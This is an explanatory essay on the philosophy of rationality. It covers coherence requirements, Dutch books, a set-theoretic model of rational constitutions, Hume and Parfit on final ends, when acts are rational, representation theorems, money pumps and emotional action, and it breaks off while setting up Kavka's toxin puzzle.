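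If people have reason to do whatever rationality requires, the narrow reading implies that Ava has a reason to intend to kill everyone merely because she believes she ought to. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because an attitude that nothing supports would create support for further attitudes. The same problem affects beliefs. If merely believing something gave a person a reason to believe whatever follows from it, every belief would support itself, because every proposition follows from itself.

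Defenders of the narrow reading reply that the two ways of becoming coherent are not equally good. Suppose the doctor believes that she ought to phone a patient's family, cannot face the call, and for that reason stops believing that she ought to make it. She is coherent again, but she got there by rationalising. Defenders of the wide reading can agree that this is irrational, but they say it breaks a separate rule about what people may base their attitudes on. This answer seems right, because the problem is how the doctor changed her mind. Another doctor could sensibly give up the same belief after learning that a colleague had already phoned.

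The wide reading doesn't completely remove the problem of bootstrapping. If Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief, she can comply only by forming the intention. Suppose she has a reason to comply, and that a reason to do something is also a reason to take any necessary means to it. Then she again has a reason to intend to kill everyone. Some philosophers reject the second assumption. Michael Bratman instead rejects the first, arguing that the reason to be coherent lapses when someone cannot change the attitudes involved.

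Problems like these lead Niko Kolodny to the more radical conclusion that there is no reason to be coherent as such. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) takes the middle position that coherence might have no importance in isolation but still matter as part of a wider account of rationality or justification.

People can judge Ava without settling any of this. Her belief conflicts with her lack of the intention, so one of them has to change. She should give up the belief, since nothing supports it.

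### Two tickets and a lost cent

Credences can also be incoherent together, even when the evidence permits each one. Suppose someone's evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 that it will rain tomorrow, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 that it will not. If she has a credence of 0.61 in rain and 0.40 in no rain, her credences add up to 1.01, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

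Two bets show the mistake. One ticket pays a dollar if it rains, and the other pays a dollar if it does not. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 61 cents for the first ticket and 40 cents for the second, or $1.01 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she will get a dollar back and lose a cent. If her credences were 0.60 and 0.39, she would be willing to sell both tickets for a total of 99 cents, and she would lose a cent when she had to pay out a dollar.

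A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The loss is probably not what makes a person with incoherent credences irrational, since she might never bet, and only someone who knew her credences could be sure of exploiting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers regard the loss as a symptom of existing irrationality. It adds that there is no obvious way to build a Dutch book against an akratic person, so vulnerability to sure losses could not explain every kind of incoherence.

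### Is rationality only coherence?

In the ticket case, each attitude has enough support, but the combination is incoherent. The case is therefore an important test for theories about how the two checks are related. Some philosophers think rationality is only coherence, others think it is only responding correctly to reasons, and others think there are two kinds of rationality, neither of which reduces to the other.

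Broome holds the first view. He argues that rationality is a property of the mind, so if two people's minds are otherwise exactly alike, they are equally rational. A hotel guest may have a decisive reason to jump from the window because the building is on fire, but have no idea that it is and believe that he ought not to jump. Broome finds it implausible to call him rational in any way for intending to jump.

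The guest, like Broome's misled driver, is a problem only for the view that rationality means responding to all the facts. To show that a person's evidence matters, Fogal and Worsnip compare two versions of a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone is about to drink a glass of petrol that he believes is gin and tonic. In one version, a barman served him the glass when he ordered a gin and tonic, and it looks and smells like one. In the other, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol. Drinking it is irrational only in the garage, although the contents of the glass and the drinker's belief about them are the same in both versions. His attitudes need not be incoherent in either, so a theory based only on coherence cannot explain the difference.

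Fogal and Worsnip also point out that Broome, in arguing against the substantive standard, says an agent's false belief is not irrational, since good evidence supports it. In saying this, he uses the standard he wants to reject.

Wedgwood counts every failure to respond to one's evidence as a kind of incoherence. On this view, the smell of petrol and the belief that the glass contains gin are themselves incoherent, which would leave no real distinction between the two checks. Fogal and Worsnip reply with two people who, in August 2020, are each 95% confident that Joe Biden will be the next president, though their evidence supports less confidence. One has overestimated the strength of the evidence, while the other correctly judges that it doesn't support 95% confidence but is 95% confident anyway. Only the second person's confidence conflicts with her own judgment of the evidence. If we called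 both people incoherent, we would need another word for what is wrong only with her.

### Is it only responding to reasons?

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord hold the second view. Worsnip (2018), reviewing Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality*, explains that on this view, when someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them must lack sufficient support. This works well for contradictory beliefs, because no body of evidence sufficiently supports both a claim and its negation. The view also makes it easy to see why incoherence matters, since a person with incoherent attitudes always has at least one that her reasons count against.

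The main objection comes from permissive cases, in which a person's reasons allow more than one attitude. The ticket buyer is an example if her evidence permits each of her credences. Worsnip adds a diner choosing between three dishes, each delicious in its own way. Her reasons might permit her to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, even though these preferences together form a cycle. The same can happen with means and ends. Someone may be free to go to the supermarket or stay at home, and know that she can get there only by bike. Her reasons allow her to intend to go and also allow her not to intend to get on her bike, but it is irrational to combine the two.

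Lord replies that forming an attitude changes a person's reasons. A diner may start out free to have dessert or not. Once she intends to have it, this intention weakens her reasons for intending not to, so that they are no longer sufficient.

Staffel argues in *Reasons Fundamentalism and Rational Uncertainty* that this reply works badly for credences. Bob tastes a cocktail, and the taste permits any credence between 0.6 and 0.7 that it contains cherry bitters. He settles on 0.65. For Lord's reply to work, Bob's choice must make 0.35 the only credence in "no cherry bitters" that his reasons support. Ordinarily, a new fact weakens evidence by making it a worse guide to the truth. For example, if a witness says that a car was navy blue and we learn that she saw it briefly in the dark, her report becomes a worse guide to the car's colour. Bob's choice of 0.65 has no such effect, because the taste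 is as good a guide to the ingredients as before.

Staffel also objects to the condition in Lord's theory that a fact counts among someone's reasons only if she is in a position to know it. People often can't tell exactly how confident they are. If Bob can't identify his two credences, the theory wouldn't require him to make them add up to 1, even though they seem just as incoherent as they would if he could.

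Another way out is to deny that there are permissive cases, at least for credences, and say that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Staffel thinks this does not help Lord. Most people who hold this view admit that human beings often cannot work out exactly what that credence is. On Lord's theory, evidence gives someone a reason for a credence only if she is in a position to know how to use it to reach that credence. Someone who cannot work out the credence her evidence supports would therefore lack sufficient reason for it.

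Kiesewetter gives a separate explanation of why it can be irrational to intend an end but not the means. A person who does this risks wasting effort on a plan she will not complete, which gives her a reason to avoid the combination. He accepts that this reason may be absent or outweighed, and that the combination is then not irrational. Worsnip objects that this makes the theory disjointed, because Kiesewetter explains other kinds of incoherence differently and permissive cases threaten those explanations too.

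In his later *Review of Fitting Things Together*, Kiesewetter questions whether the diner's circular preferences must be irrational. People who prefer one thing to another usually also judge it to be better, and circular judgments about what is better cannot all have support. Kiesewetter thinks that if the diner makes no such judgments and forms no circular intentions, the intuition that she is irrational is weak enough to give up for a more unified theory.

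That is reasonable to say about the dishes, but less so about the tickets. Credences of 0.61 and 0.40 seem incoherent whatever else the person thinks or plans. Kiesewetter could still say that the person's evidence supports a range of credence but no exact number within it, so neither credence has enough support. But then many ordinary exact credences would also lack support.

### Are there two kinds of rationality?

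Fogal and Worsnip conclude that there are two kinds of rationality. They add an argument that does not depend on permissive cases. Tom believes he is Superman, and this belief is unsupported. When we learn that he also believes he can't fly, we discover a further fault, even though this second belief has good support. On a theory where lack of support is the only fault, Tom seems to have just one fault instead of two.

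Kiesewetter has a good answer to this. Having an unsupported belief is a different fault from having a combination of beliefs that could not all have support under any circumstances. Tom has both faults and Tim only the first, so the theory can count them separately. This doesn't help with permissive cases, where every attitude has enough support, so those cases remain the better argument for two kinds of rationality.

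Anyone who believes in two kinds of rationality still has to explain what makes a combination of attitudes incoherent. Worsnip argues in *Fitting Things Together* that attitudes are incoherent when part of having them is being disposed to revise at least one of them when fully aware of them all. Suppose the Venice traveller has all his attitudes clearly in mind and feels no pressure to buy a ticket, give up the trip or change his view of what it takes to get there. We would start to doubt that he really intends to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that akrasia is a difficulty for this proposal, because some people seem to know exactly what they ought to do and calmly not intend to do it. Worsnip must deny either that such people exist or that they are incoherent.

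Way (2022), reviewing *Fitting Things Together*, and Kiesewetter both ask what makes coherence and responding to reasons two kinds of the same thing. Kiesewetter argues that if nothing does, Worsnip and Broome differ only over how to use the word "rationality".

Way suggests that the incoherence of a combination might be a reason against having it. Rationality would then still be responding correctly to reasons, some of which coherence would provide. This could account for the ticket buyer, who would have a reason against holding her two credences together but not against holding either one. But this suggestion assumes that there is a reason to be coherent, which Kolodny denies.

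Singh's *Rationality Reunified* proposes that both kinds of rationality come from a commitment to getting things right. People can't simply make sure their attitudes are correct, so they follow their evidence and avoid combinations that guarantee a mistake. If the diner has settled what matters to her in a meal, the three dishes can't each be more worth choosing than the next in a circle, so at least one of her preferences must be incorrect. But someone who believes that the vicar committed a murder, and also that her evidence doesn't support this, seems incoherent even though both beliefs could be true. Singh accepts that guaranteed mistakes can't explain this case, and so counts lack of support as another way for an attitude to fail.

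### Rationality as a property of a whole set

If a fault can lie in a combination, it makes sense to apply "rational" to everything a person believes, wants and intends, taken together. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022) model this idea mathematically in *Abstract rationality*. In their model, *M* is the set of all possible attitudes, and a person's "constitution" *C* is the subset of *M* that she has. A theory of rationality *T* is a list of the constitutions that count as rational.

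In the traveller's case, let *M* contain only the intention to visit Venice (*v*), the belief that buying a ticket is a necessary means to this (*b*), and the intention to buy one (*k*). These three attitudes form eight possible constitutions, including the empty one. If the only rule is that anyone with *v* and *b* must also have *k*, all but one of these are rational. The exception is the traveller's, {*v*, *b*}.

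Dietrich and colleagues define three ways in which a constitution can be in order:

| Condition | Definition | The traveller's {*v*, *b*} |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Some rational constitution contains all of *C*, so adding attitudes (or none) could make it rational | Yes, because {*v*, *b*, *k*} is rational |
| Complete | *C* contains some rational constitution, so removing attitudes (or none) could make it rational | Yes, because {*v*} is rational |
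| Closed | *C* includes every attitude that all the rational constitutions containing *C* have in common | No, because *k* is missing |

The traveller's attitudes are therefore consistent, and his fault is that he lacks one. Circular preferences, by contrast, are inconsistent, because no added attitude could make them rational.

Dietrich and colleagues prove that each condition corresponds to a familiar type of rule. As long as *T* counts at least one constitution as rational, a constitution is consistent exactly when it obeys every rule of *T* that forbids having all of certain attitudes together. It is complete exactly when it obeys every rule that forbids having none of certain attitudes. It is closed exactly when it obeys every rule that requires anyone with certain attitudes to have a certain further one. Completeness need not be demanding, since every constitution is complete if a theory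 counts having no attitudes at all as rational.

The model fits the wide reading of requirements. The traveller could reach a rational constitution by adding *k*, dropping *v* or dropping *b*, and all three results are equally rational under the theory. The model also allows for Broome's exception, because a forbidden combination can consist of a single attitude, such as the belief that *p* and not-*p*. The ticket buyer breaks a rule against combining a credence of 0.61 in rain with one of 0.40 in no rain.

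But the model does not settle which constitutions belong on the list. It also describes only attitudes, so two people with the same attitudes count as equally rational even if their evidence differs, unless the theory changes with the evidence. This would be true of the drinkers in the bar and the garage if they had the same attitudes.

### Can a final end be irrational?

A rule that forbids a single attitude could, in principle, forbid a desire. A desire for something as a means is easy to criticise, since the thing may not work. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, and it is much less clear what could make wanting it irrational.

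Hume wrote that he would not be going against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He thought people could call a passion unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief that something exists or led someone to choose inadequate means to an end. In both cases the real mistake is in the person's beliefs. Broome takes Hume to mean that preferring the world's destruction would break no requirement of rationality, and assumes that Hume recognised strong moral and prudential reasons against it. On this reading, Hume's remark fits the view that rationality is only coherence.

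Coherence still rules out the preference for nearly everyone, because most people want many things that would disappear along with the world. Someone who cared only about avoiding scratches would escape the criticism.

Many examples of pointless ends that seem to count against Hume are not decisive. Fogal and Worsnip describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting brings her no great pleasure, serves no worthwhile purpose and keeps her from doing other things. They call her intention irrational because she lacks sufficient reason for it. A follower of Hume could agree that it is irrational, but on the grounds that the counting gets in the way of other things she wants.

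Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is harder to explain in this way. The man cares about his future pains much as anyone does, unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the pain will feel as bad on Tuesday as on any other day and that he will hate it then. His preferences at any one moment can fit together. What he wants on Monday conflicts with what he will want on Tuesday, but whether rationality requires attitudes to fit together across time is a separate dispute. Parfit thinks the man is irrational because the day on which a pain falls is no reason to care less about it.

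Hume's followers can suggest that we are reacting to a hidden mistake, because we may be unable to imagine a real person with this pattern of concern without supposing that he has some strange belief about Tuesdays. This may explain part of the reaction. But Parfit's description rules out such a belief, and the man's choice still looks irrational to many people who keep the description in mind.

Another strategy is to criticise ends only for incoherence. Some philosophers hold that a person has a reason to do something if she would want to do it once her attitudes were fully coherent. On this view, an unusual end conflicts with her reasons only if it would disappear when she corrected her other attitudes. If the Tuesday man's attitudes are already coherent, he has nothing to correct, and his indifference stays. If they are not, he can usually make them coherent in more than one way, and some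 of those ways may leave his indifference in place.

Kiesewetter's theory directly implies that the man is irrational, because no sufficient reasons could possibly support his attitude. But Kiesewetter also wants to reserve the word "irrational" for guaranteed failures, so that small lapses don't count, and Worsnip questions whether "could not possibly" draws the line in the right place. Suppose a basic moral truth that holds in every possible situation makes one act very slightly better than another. Sufficient reasons could not possibly support choosing the worse act, so this tiny lapse would count as irrational. Yet a gross misjudgment of ordinary evidence might not count, because the belief could have had support in other circumstances. Worsnip proposes instead to call a single attitude irrational when its support falls far enough short. That would cover the Tuesday man if people have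 reasons to care about their future pain whether or not they already do, which Hume's followers deny.

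## Judging an act

Nina decides to leave her umbrella at home and then walks out without it. If her decision was irrational, people will probably call the act irrational too. They may have found a fault in the act itself, or they may only be repeating their criticism of the decision.

### Can an act be reasonable?

Hume argues that acts cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he defines reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but acts, passions and exertions of the will represent nothing. Hume calls them "original facts and realities" and concludes that they can be neither contrary to reason nor in agreement with it.

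When a false judgment causes an act, Hume places the mistake in the judgment, as he does with passions that rest on false beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks that a distant fruit is delicious, and chooses a bad way of getting to it, makes one error about the fruit and one about the means. Hume finds no third error in the act. According to Hume, people can call the act unreasonable only in "a figurative and improper way of speaking".

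Hume's argument depends on his definition of reason. Intentions are not true or false either, yet the Venice traveller was irrational in what he intended. If an intention can be irrational without being false, Hume needs another argument to show that an act cannot be irrational.

Even Hume's figurative sense gives the wrong verdicts. In that sense, an act is unreasonable when the judgment behind it is false. The tired doctor's prescription is then not unreasonable, because her badly supported belief happened to be true. But a doctor who relied on a normally accurate test on the one day it was wrong would have acted unreasonably. We get better verdicts if we ask whether the judgment was irrational instead of whether it was false.

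### Acts and the attitudes behind them

That change leads to the view that an act gets its status from the attitudes behind it. Broome's account of acts is one version. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Architecture of Reason* describes a more detailed one by the philosopher Robert Audi. Audi thinks that acts rest on desires much as some beliefs rest on others. A rational act needs a rational desire and a rational belief that the act will help to satisfy it. Audi uses "desire" broadly, to include intentions. Many desires are for means to something else, but these ultimately rest on wanting things for their own sake. For example, a swimmer may want to go on swimming just for the refreshing feel of the water.

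Audi, unlike Hume, thinks these final desires can also be well or badly grounded, depending on the person's experience. An act can therefore go wrong because the person miscalculated the means or because the end was not worth wanting. Audi explains the rationality of persons by the rationality of their beliefs, desires and acts, while Broome works in the opposite order, starting with rational persons.

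Slips give some support to the idea that acts have no rationality separate from that of the attitudes behind them. Suppose Nina sensibly decides to take her umbrella but absent-mindedly picks up a walking stick. Nothing is wrong with her beliefs, her desires or her intention. She has made a mistake, but "absent-minded" describes it better than "irrational".

Whether an act is rational is less clear when someone else has implanted the attitudes behind it. Audi allows that a person could behave rationally while a demon fed him vivid hallucinations. But he also says that rationality requires autonomy, the power to direct one's conduct by one's own reasons. The reviewer compares the demon's victim with a woman to whom surgeons have given new values that she cannot shed. Audi's requirement implies that her first acts after the operation are not rational, although she responds to her experience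 as well as the demon's victim does. The reviewer concludes that Audi needs to explain why a person's attitudes must be truly her own.

Other philosophers start from the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, they argue that because practical reasoning is working out what to do, its forms should follow from the structure of action. Baking a cake, for example, has parts such as breaking eggs and heating the oven, and the baker does each of them for the sake of the whole. If that order is already present in what she does, means-end reasoning may not belong only to her beliefs and desires. This would make action more important to the theory of rationality, but it would not yet show that an act can be irrational when nothing is wrong in the agent's mind.

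### The umbrella

Suppose Nina's credence in rain is 0.3, and her evidence supports that figure. Carrying the umbrella is a small nuisance, so taking it is worth 8 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains.

| Act | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

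Leaving the umbrella is irrational, even if the day stays dry and Nina ends up with the best outcome in the table. Over a hundred mornings like this one, she could expect a total of about 700 if she always left it and about 800 if she always took it. Leaving it would be the better choice only if her credence in rain were below 0.2.

Now suppose she takes the umbrella for a bad reason. A magpie has landed on her windowsill, and she believes that anyone who sees a magpie must carry something black all day to avoid bad luck. The umbrella is black, and the chance of rain plays no part in her decision. Taking the umbrella is still rational for her, given her credence and how she values the outcomes, but she is not rational in taking it.

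It is tempting to say that taking an umbrella is rational as a general type of act, while Nina's particular act on this morning is not. Laurier, in *In Search of Objective Agent Rationality*, rejects this explanation. Her particular act is an act of taking an umbrella, so if that type of act is rational for her, this instance of it is too. What goes wrong is how she came to do it. (Whether an act can also gain support from a useful disposition behind it is a separate dispute.)

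### What the second verdict adds

Laurier's first proposal is that a person is rational in doing something if and only if:

1. The act results from a rational process that starts from a rational basis. The basis is the set of attitudes that cause the act, either directly or by way of other attitudes.
2. The act is rational for her given all her other attitudes.
3. She is rational in having those other attitudes.

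He calls an act rational if it is permitted, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative. Two acts can therefore both be rational for someone when neither is better than the other.

A process can be irrational even when each cause, taken alone, permits the act. In Laurier's example, someone believes that it is sunny, which permits him to wear sunglasses. If he also believes that the radio has forecast snow, the two beliefs together might not permit him to wear them. The first condition must therefore apply to everything that led to the act, taken together. Checking a chain of reasoning one link at a time is also not enough, because a first attitude can permit a second, and the second can permit an act, without the first permitting the act.

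The third condition could lead to a regress. If Nina takes the umbrella because she thinks it may rain, we have to ask whether she is rational in thinking so, and then whether she is rational in holding the attitudes that belief rests on. Laurier answers that some attitudes do not currently rest on any others. Nina's belief that the clouds are dark, for example, may come directly from looking at them. No reasoning led to it, so there is none to criticise, and Laurier counts the process behind it as rational by default.

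That stops the regress but leaves a circle. Nina also believes that her train leaves at nine. Under the third condition, she is rational in her belief about the clouds only if she is rational in her belief about the train, and vice versa, although the two beliefs are unrelated. Laurier therefore applies the condition only to the attitudes that the act is actually based on. Causes do not run in a circle at any one moment, so the questions end.

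He also replaces the second condition, because it would be odd if someone could be rational in doing something that left her in an irrational overall state. The replacement requires that all of a person's attitudes and acts, including the new one, form a set in which each member is permitted given the rest.

This demand seems too strong. If Nina also holds contradictory beliefs about tax law, her attitudes do not form a permitted set, so by this standard she would not be rational in taking the umbrella even if she took it because of the forecast. Laurier replies that in such cases we may really be praising the process behind the act, and that in many contexts the process matters most.

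But he can't drop the demand, because he needs it to deal with the magpie. Suppose Nina picked up the superstition from her grandmother and none of her other attitudes sustains it now. It then counts by default as having a rational process behind it, just like her belief about the clouds. Only the demand on her whole set of attitudes excludes it, because the rest of what she knows about birds and umbrellas gives her good grounds to abandon it. He could instead require only that the rest of her attitudes permit each attitude on which the act rests. The superstition would still fail, and her views on tax would have no bearing on whether the act is rational.

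Unlike a belief, a finished act cannot gain better reasons later, but Laurier notes a partial exception for acts that take time. If Nina sets out with the umbrella because of the magpie, then hears the forecast and keeps carrying the umbrella because of the forecast, she may be acting rationally from then on.

### Facts the person does not know

So far we have judged Nina's act by her own attitudes, but Laurier points out that there is more than one way to do this. Suppose she gets the arithmetic wrong and concludes that leaving the umbrella is best. On what Laurier calls the objective perspective, taking it is best, given her credence and values. On the subjective perspective, we go by her own judgment, which favours leaving it. On the subjunctive perspective, we go by what she would judge if she thought carefully, which is probably that she should take it.

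Other philosophers use "objective rationality" for something that depends on facts outside the person's mind. They would say that staying is subjectively rational and jumping is objectively rational for the guest in Broome's burning hotel, who doesn't know about the fire.

Broome replies that this is not rationality, because it does not depend only on the guest's mind. A second guest could have exactly the same thoughts and experiences in a hotel that is not on fire. It would not be rational in any way for him to intend to jump. If so, the same intention cannot make the first guest rational, since the two cases differ only in whether the hotel is on fire.

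In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit describes the opposite case, in which he falsely believes that his hotel is on fire and jumps into a canal. His act may be rational although he has no reason to jump. Parfit therefore separates what people have most reason to do, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for them to do, which depends on their beliefs. The two match when people know the relevant facts. On this view, the objective verdict is right that Broome's guest has a decisive reason to jump, but it is not a verdict about rationality.

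Laurier defends a similar limit against the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who suggested that having borrowed a book from Pierre may be enough to make it rational to return it. Laurier finds this odd if the borrower has forgotten the loan and now thinks the book is his own, though returning it might still be morally right. Laurier adds that further facts can always outweigh a reason, so if unknown facts counted, we would need a complete history of the world to settle whether an act was rational.

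People who think rationality means responding to reasons can accept all this if they count only the reasons available to the person, as the smell of petrol was to the drinker in the garage. Broome's guest has no available reason to jump unless he notices a sign of the fire, such as smoke. If he does notice one, his state of mind is different too, as Broome requires.

How well this reply works depends on what "available" means. Lord requires that the person be in a position to know the fact, which raises a problem. Suppose two guests have the same experience of smoke, but one smells a real fire and the other a theatrical smoke machine. Only the first is in a position to know that there is a fire. If the fire itself were one of his reasons, the two guests could differ in rationality even though their minds were alike. It seems better to say that both have the same evidence of a fire, and that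 both should leave.

### Reading values off a pattern of choices

The umbrella table contained numbers for what each outcome is worth to Nina, and those numbers have to come from somewhere. One answer is that they summarise her preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this is possible if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions:

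- She can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Her preferences do not run in a circle.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Her preference between two gambles stays the same if someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

If she meets these conditions, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

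To find the utilities, we can set Nina's best outcome (dry without an umbrella) at 10 and her worst (wet without one) at 0. We then offer her a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a gamble between those two outcomes. If she is indifferent when the gamble has an 80% chance of the best outcome, carrying the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The values 0 and 10 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a temperature scale.

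Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the chances as given. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive a person's credences from her preferences as well, under stronger conditions. The basic idea is that a person's choices between bets reveal her credences. If Nina is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100 is red, her credence in rain is 0.3.

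If utilities only summarise preferences, the umbrella scores 8 against 7 because Nina prefers it, which reverses the usual explanation of a choice. We also can't call a single act irrational from that act alone. If she leaves the umbrella at home, perhaps she hates carrying it and taking it scores only 6. Only her other choices could show that the act is inconsistent with her preferences.

The theorems also don't show that what she wants is worth wanting, since someone with consistent preferences could still spend her life on worthless aims. Parfit observes that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of desires, but he thinks that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving.

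### A fault in none of the choices

Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utilities can fit all three choices, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Yet each choice might be sensible on its own, and any two of them are consistent, so any fault lies in the three choices taken together.

The money pump is the usual argument that cyclic preferences are a fault. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader gives her C and offers to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging a cent each time. If she accepts every swap, she ends up with C again and three cents poorer. But she could avoid this loss by looking ahead and refusing the first offer.

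*Rational choice* defends some circular preferences. It judges everything a person is disposed to choose, taken together, by whether her choices can defeat her own ends. On its definition, she is rational if no sequence of decisions could lead her to an outcome that she would have rejected in a direct choice from everything available at the start. Suppose that restaurant A serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, while restaurant B serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. You pick A and then order egg, although you would have chosen only salad if someone had offered you all four dishes at once. None of these choices is wrong alone, but together they keep you from the salad.

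A circle does not have to lead to that result. The paper describes someone who will accept extra pain for extra money if the increase in pain, in volts, is no more than the cube root of the increase in dollars. She compares three outcomes:

| Comparison | Extra money | Cube root | Extra pain | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 and 1 volt, against nothing | $2 | 1.26 | 1 volt | The $2 and 1 volt |
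| $4 and 2 volts, against $2 and 1 volt | $2 | 1.26 | 1 volt | The $4 and 2 volts |
| $4 and 2 volts, against nothing | $4 | 1.59 | 2 volts | Nothing |

Suppose that whichever of three outcomes an agent gets, there is another she would choose over it. If she would still be willing to take any of the three when all were on offer together, then no series of choices among them can leave her with something she would have turned down at the start.

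The definition is meant to give an irrational person an argument she can accept by her own standards. It does this in the salad example, because you wanted the salad yourself. But because it uses only the person's own standards, it is a minimal test. A critic may think that the woman in the pain example should be troubled by having no settled view of how much pain a dollar is worth, but she can consistently reply that she is content with whatever she gets. The same disagreement affects the argument that capable machines must have coherent preferences.

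### Describing the options

Some apparently circular preferences turn out not to be circular when we describe the options more fully. Suppose a man prefers a lecture to visiting his aunt, visiting his aunt to staying at home, and staying at home to the lecture. He finds the lecture dull, but it would give him a decent excuse not to visit. Staying at home when he could have visited would feel like neglect. He therefore sees staying at home as two different options, depending on what else he could have done. His preferences are not circular, because he ranks staying at home when he could have gone to the lecture first, the lecture second, the visit third, and staying at home when he could have visited last.

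This defence can be used too freely. If "an apple instead of a banana" and "an apple instead of a cherry" always count as different options, nobody's preferences ever run in a circle, and the condition excludes nothing. One limit is to count two options as different only when what distinguishes them could give the person a sensible reason to prefer one. Neglecting an aunt is such a difference, but the mere presence of a cherry usually isn't. This limit lets the condition exclude some preferences again, but applying it requires judging which reasons are sensible, so testing the pattern of preferences still involves asking what supports each one.

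Whether a single act is rational also depends on what other options there are. If Nina has a light raincoat that would be worth 9 to her in any weather, taking the umbrella is no longer rational, although its value has not changed. Laurier notes that the alternative to an act is usually another act that it rules out, not doing nothing. One act may rule out another only because of circumstances. A man who can afford an apple or an ice cream, but not both, has to choose between them, but if prices fell, buying both might be rational.

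### Acting out of emotion

Everything so far has assumed that people act to get something they want. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse described acts that do not seem to fit this assumption. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) lists some of her examples, including kicking a door in anger, jumping for joy, gouging holes in a hated person's picture and rolling in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. Hursthouse argued that people usually do such things intentionally, that they would not do them without the emotion, and that they do not do them for a reason. The grieving man wants to roll in the clothes but does not believe that doing so will achieve anything.

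She called these actions arational, meaning that people do not do them for a reason. This leaves open whether we can assess the actions as rational or irrational.

Her claim threatens the common view that every intentional act comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Michael Smith replies that the widower has both, since he wants to roll in the clothes and believes that he can do so by moving as he is. Smith admits that this explains very little unless we add that the man is grieving and that grief disposes people to such desires. Scarantino and Nielsen disagree with this account because they think the emotion produces the act more directly than by supplying a belief and a desire.

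Peter Goldie suggests that some of these acts express wishes. For example, Jane hates Joan and would like to scratch her eyes out. She is too civilised to do it, so she imagines doing it and attacks Joan's photograph. But people often imagine such things and do nothing, so the wish does not explain why Jane acts. Goldie also accepts that kicking a table out of anger may have no symbolic meaning.

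Scarantino and Nielsen themselves hold that an emotion is a tendency to act in a certain way that takes priority over other things. On this view, some of Hursthouse's examples are ordinary attempts to achieve the emotion's goal. In others, the person redirects the behaviour towards something else, as animals do when their motives are blocked or conflict.

Other philosophers have looked for reasons that Hursthouse missed. Tappolet (2024), in *Replies*, discusses Jules Salomone-Sehr's suggestion that people express emotions because it is good for them, even if they are only dimly aware of this. She accepts that this may sometimes be true, but doubts that the widower is aiming at his own good. That aim would also not explain why he rolls in the clothes instead of, say, washing them.

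In *The Problem of Expressive Action*, Bennett (2021) responds that people can act for "expressive reasons", which are reasons to do justice to a situation without trying to change it. In Homer's *Iliad*, Achilles drags Hector's body around the walls of Troy because Hector killed his beloved Patroclus. Bennett thinks that readers can understand why this seemed to Achilles the thing to do, without approving of it. They could not understand it this way if grief had simply triggered the behaviour. Similarly, for a man whose wife has died, rolling in her clothes fits the loss in a way that washing them does not.

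This shows how an emotional act can have a point for the person who does it. The explanation is less convincing for a kick at a door. Even when an act has such a point, the reason may be a poor one. Achilles may have thought, wrongly, that his treatment of the body did justice to his loss.

An act can also be open to criticism when it was not done for a reason. Suppose a man in a rage kicks a door with a toe he knows is broken. He wants the toe to heal and believes the kick will make it worse. If he also believes he ought not to kick the door, he is akratic, and on Broome's account both his intention and his kick are irrational. The widower may have no such conflict. Broome counts an attitude as rational if it is not irrational, so on his account the widower's act may be rational even though it was not a means to anything.

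If critical reasoning produced neither act, Forcehimes would have to call both arational in the full sense. That conclusion is as hard to accept about the man with the broken toe as it was about careless beliefs.

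## Judging a disposition or plan that leads to irrational-looking acts

People sometimes do better if they are disposed to act in ways that will be bad for them at the time. Someone who would keep a promise even when doing so is bad for her may get help that nobody would give to a person who would break it. It then makes sense for her to be disposed to keep promises. Philosophers disagree about whether this also makes it rational for her to keep a particular promise when breaking it would be better for her.

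### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines that an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will put a million dollars in your bank account tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after you are paid.

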